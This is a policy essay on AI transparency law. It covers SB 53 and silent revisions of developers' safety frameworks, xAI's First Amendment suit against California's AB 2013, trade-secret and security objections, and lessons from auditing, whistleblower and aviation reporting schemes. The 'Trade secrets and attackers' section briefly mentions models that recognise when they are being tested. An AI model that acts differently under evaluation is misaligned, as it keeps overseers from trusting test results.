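Nobody appears to have compared system cards from before and after SB 53. The nearest evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI developers' frameworks. For each material change, it checked whether a reader would have learned of it from the developer's own account of the revision.

Developers gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes under a strict standard, and 30% under a lenient one that accepted a mention of the general type of commitment. The strict figure was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made the accounts worse, but there is no sign in this sample that it helped. Language models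 did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently.

About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and developers were more likely to leave a weakening unmentioned (70%) than a strengthening (52%). Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by whether a model could substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The new version replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", and the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Critics of liability predict that developers will replace numbers with phrases that nobody can be held to, as happened here. But DeepMind made the change before SB 53 took effect, so the law is at most part of the explanation.

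Supporters can also cite the same data. New commitments rose from 40 of 153 material changes (26%) before the law took effect to 111 of 239 (46%) afterwards. Meta's revision alone accounted for 57 of the 111, and without it the later share is 34%. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also calls for frameworks, so the increase can't be attributed to SB 53 alone.

xAI published no account of any of its revisions, including one finished in June 2026 that made 44 material changes. SB 53 requires large developers to explain such changes, so this looks like a violation unless xAI gave its reasons somewhere Zhu didn't find them. He thinks lawmakers should require developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy shows the changes automatically, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

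### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. xAI argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow.

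The outcome depends largely on which of three tests the courts apply. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes these tests.

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it; few laws pass | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary | The trial judge |
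| *Zauderer* review, for some required commercial disclosures | The facts are uncontroversial, the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest, and the burden is not undue; most laws pass | California |

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continued. He treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not that it would probably win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the trade secrets claim failed at this stage because xAI hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough.

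xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, the trial court has paused its own proceedings, and the law remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI has posted its summary in the meantime.

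SB 53 may be easier to attack than AB 2013 because it asks for judgements as well as facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because companies had to "opine" on what was harmful. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, and AI researchers disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended a law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk while it considered an appeal (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025). At the hearing in January, the judges asked where factual data ends and narrative based on judgement begins (FBT Gibbons, *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*).

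California has good arguments that describing a test of whether a model helps with weapons doesn't require a developer to judge anyone else's speech, and that a developer summarising its own assessment is reporting its own view, not the state's. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, sides with the state on AB 2013 in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*.

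A broad ruling for xAI could still affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The advocates quoted there think such a ruling is unlikely but would be very damaging. Misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection, so California could probably keep its ban on misleading statements even if it could no longer require reports. Developers would then risk no more by staying silent than they do under Rule 10b-5.

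Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to the product, and avoid forcing companies to adopt the government's view of a disputed question. This advice also discourages boilerplate. A company that must report how many of its planned tests it completed, such as three of five, has little room to soften the answer, while one told to describe its approach to cyber risk can respond in general terms.

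### Trade secrets and attackers

xAI said that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries without suing, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers a problem for xAI's argument, as both summaries are quite general. He describes the redactions that SB 53 allows as a safety valve against such claims.

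In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that pesticide safety data could be a company's property, but that the government did not take that property when the company submitted data knowing the agency might disclose it. AB 2013 covers models released as far back as 2022, before the law existed, which helps xAI's trade secrets claim. A developer releasing a model today knows what SB 53 requires, so a similar claim against that law would probably be weaker.

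Few of the omissions that matter for safety are trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable because rivals don't know it, and disclosing that a developer skipped two tests would embarrass the developer but not help its rivals. Signs that a model recognises when it is being tested are closer to trade secrets if describing them would reveal how the developer builds its evaluations, but the developer could report how often they appeared without explaining the method.

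The security objection is stronger, because disclosure can help criminals in unexpected ways. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, hadn't reported the breach, apparently to press the company into paying. The rule it cited wasn't yet in force. A published biology result could do more harm, because people could use it to choose a model to help them build a weapon.

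But regulators can protect secrets without allowing permanent silence. The SEC's rule lets the US Attorney General delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety, and AT&T used that provision in 2024 before revealing that hackers had taken its customers' call records. California's confidential filings are also meant to protect secrets while keeping regulators informed.

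### Auditors, whistleblowers and protected reports

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because published reports leave a record that regulators can use later. That argument is persuasive for claims that someone will eventually check against events, but less so when a developer skips a test and nobody notices. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check.

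Illinois will require audits from 2028, but their reliability could depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit whatever the real figure. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. AI audits are harder to check than smokestack readings, so AI auditors are probably more tempted to please their clients.

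Paying whistleblowers also seems to help expose fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the False Claims Act can give whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but doesn't pay them. An AI researcher with valuable shares in her employer has more to lose by speaking up than most hospital staff do.

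Aviation offers the best evidence that people report more when they are protected from penalties. When the FAA first asked pilots to report their own mistakes in 1975, few did, because they didn't trust the agency that could punish them. NASA took over the next year. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Crimes and accidents are not protected. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. A similar scheme could work for near misses at AI companies, though a developer has to consider the whole company's liability rather than one person's licence.

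### What would settle it

CSIS calls the states laboratories that are trying out different approaches to AI law. Researchers will have trouble using them that way to study disclosure, because a developer posts one system card for the whole country, and readers in California and New York see the same one.

Researchers could instead compare developers over time by counting the checkable facts in each card, such as named tests, numerical results and reported failures, starting with cards from before 2026. California's case against OpenAI is close to an experiment. If OpenAI's cards lose detail after a ruling against it and the cards of unsued developers do not, the critics are right about the effect of lawsuits. The comparison would be rough, because there are only a handful of unsued developers and all of them are watching the case. Researchers should also separate the subjects that SB 53 requires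 a card to cover from the rest. If detail disappears only from the voluntary parts, lawmakers can fix most of the problem by requiring cards to cover more subjects.

Counting the facts in a card doesn't show what the developer left out. Only someone with the test records can measure that, and the Illinois auditors may be the first outsiders able to do so. If the state required them to report how many tests each developer planned, how many it ran and how many appeared in the card, researchers could calculate what share of the evidence reaches the public and whether it rises or falls after a lawsuit.
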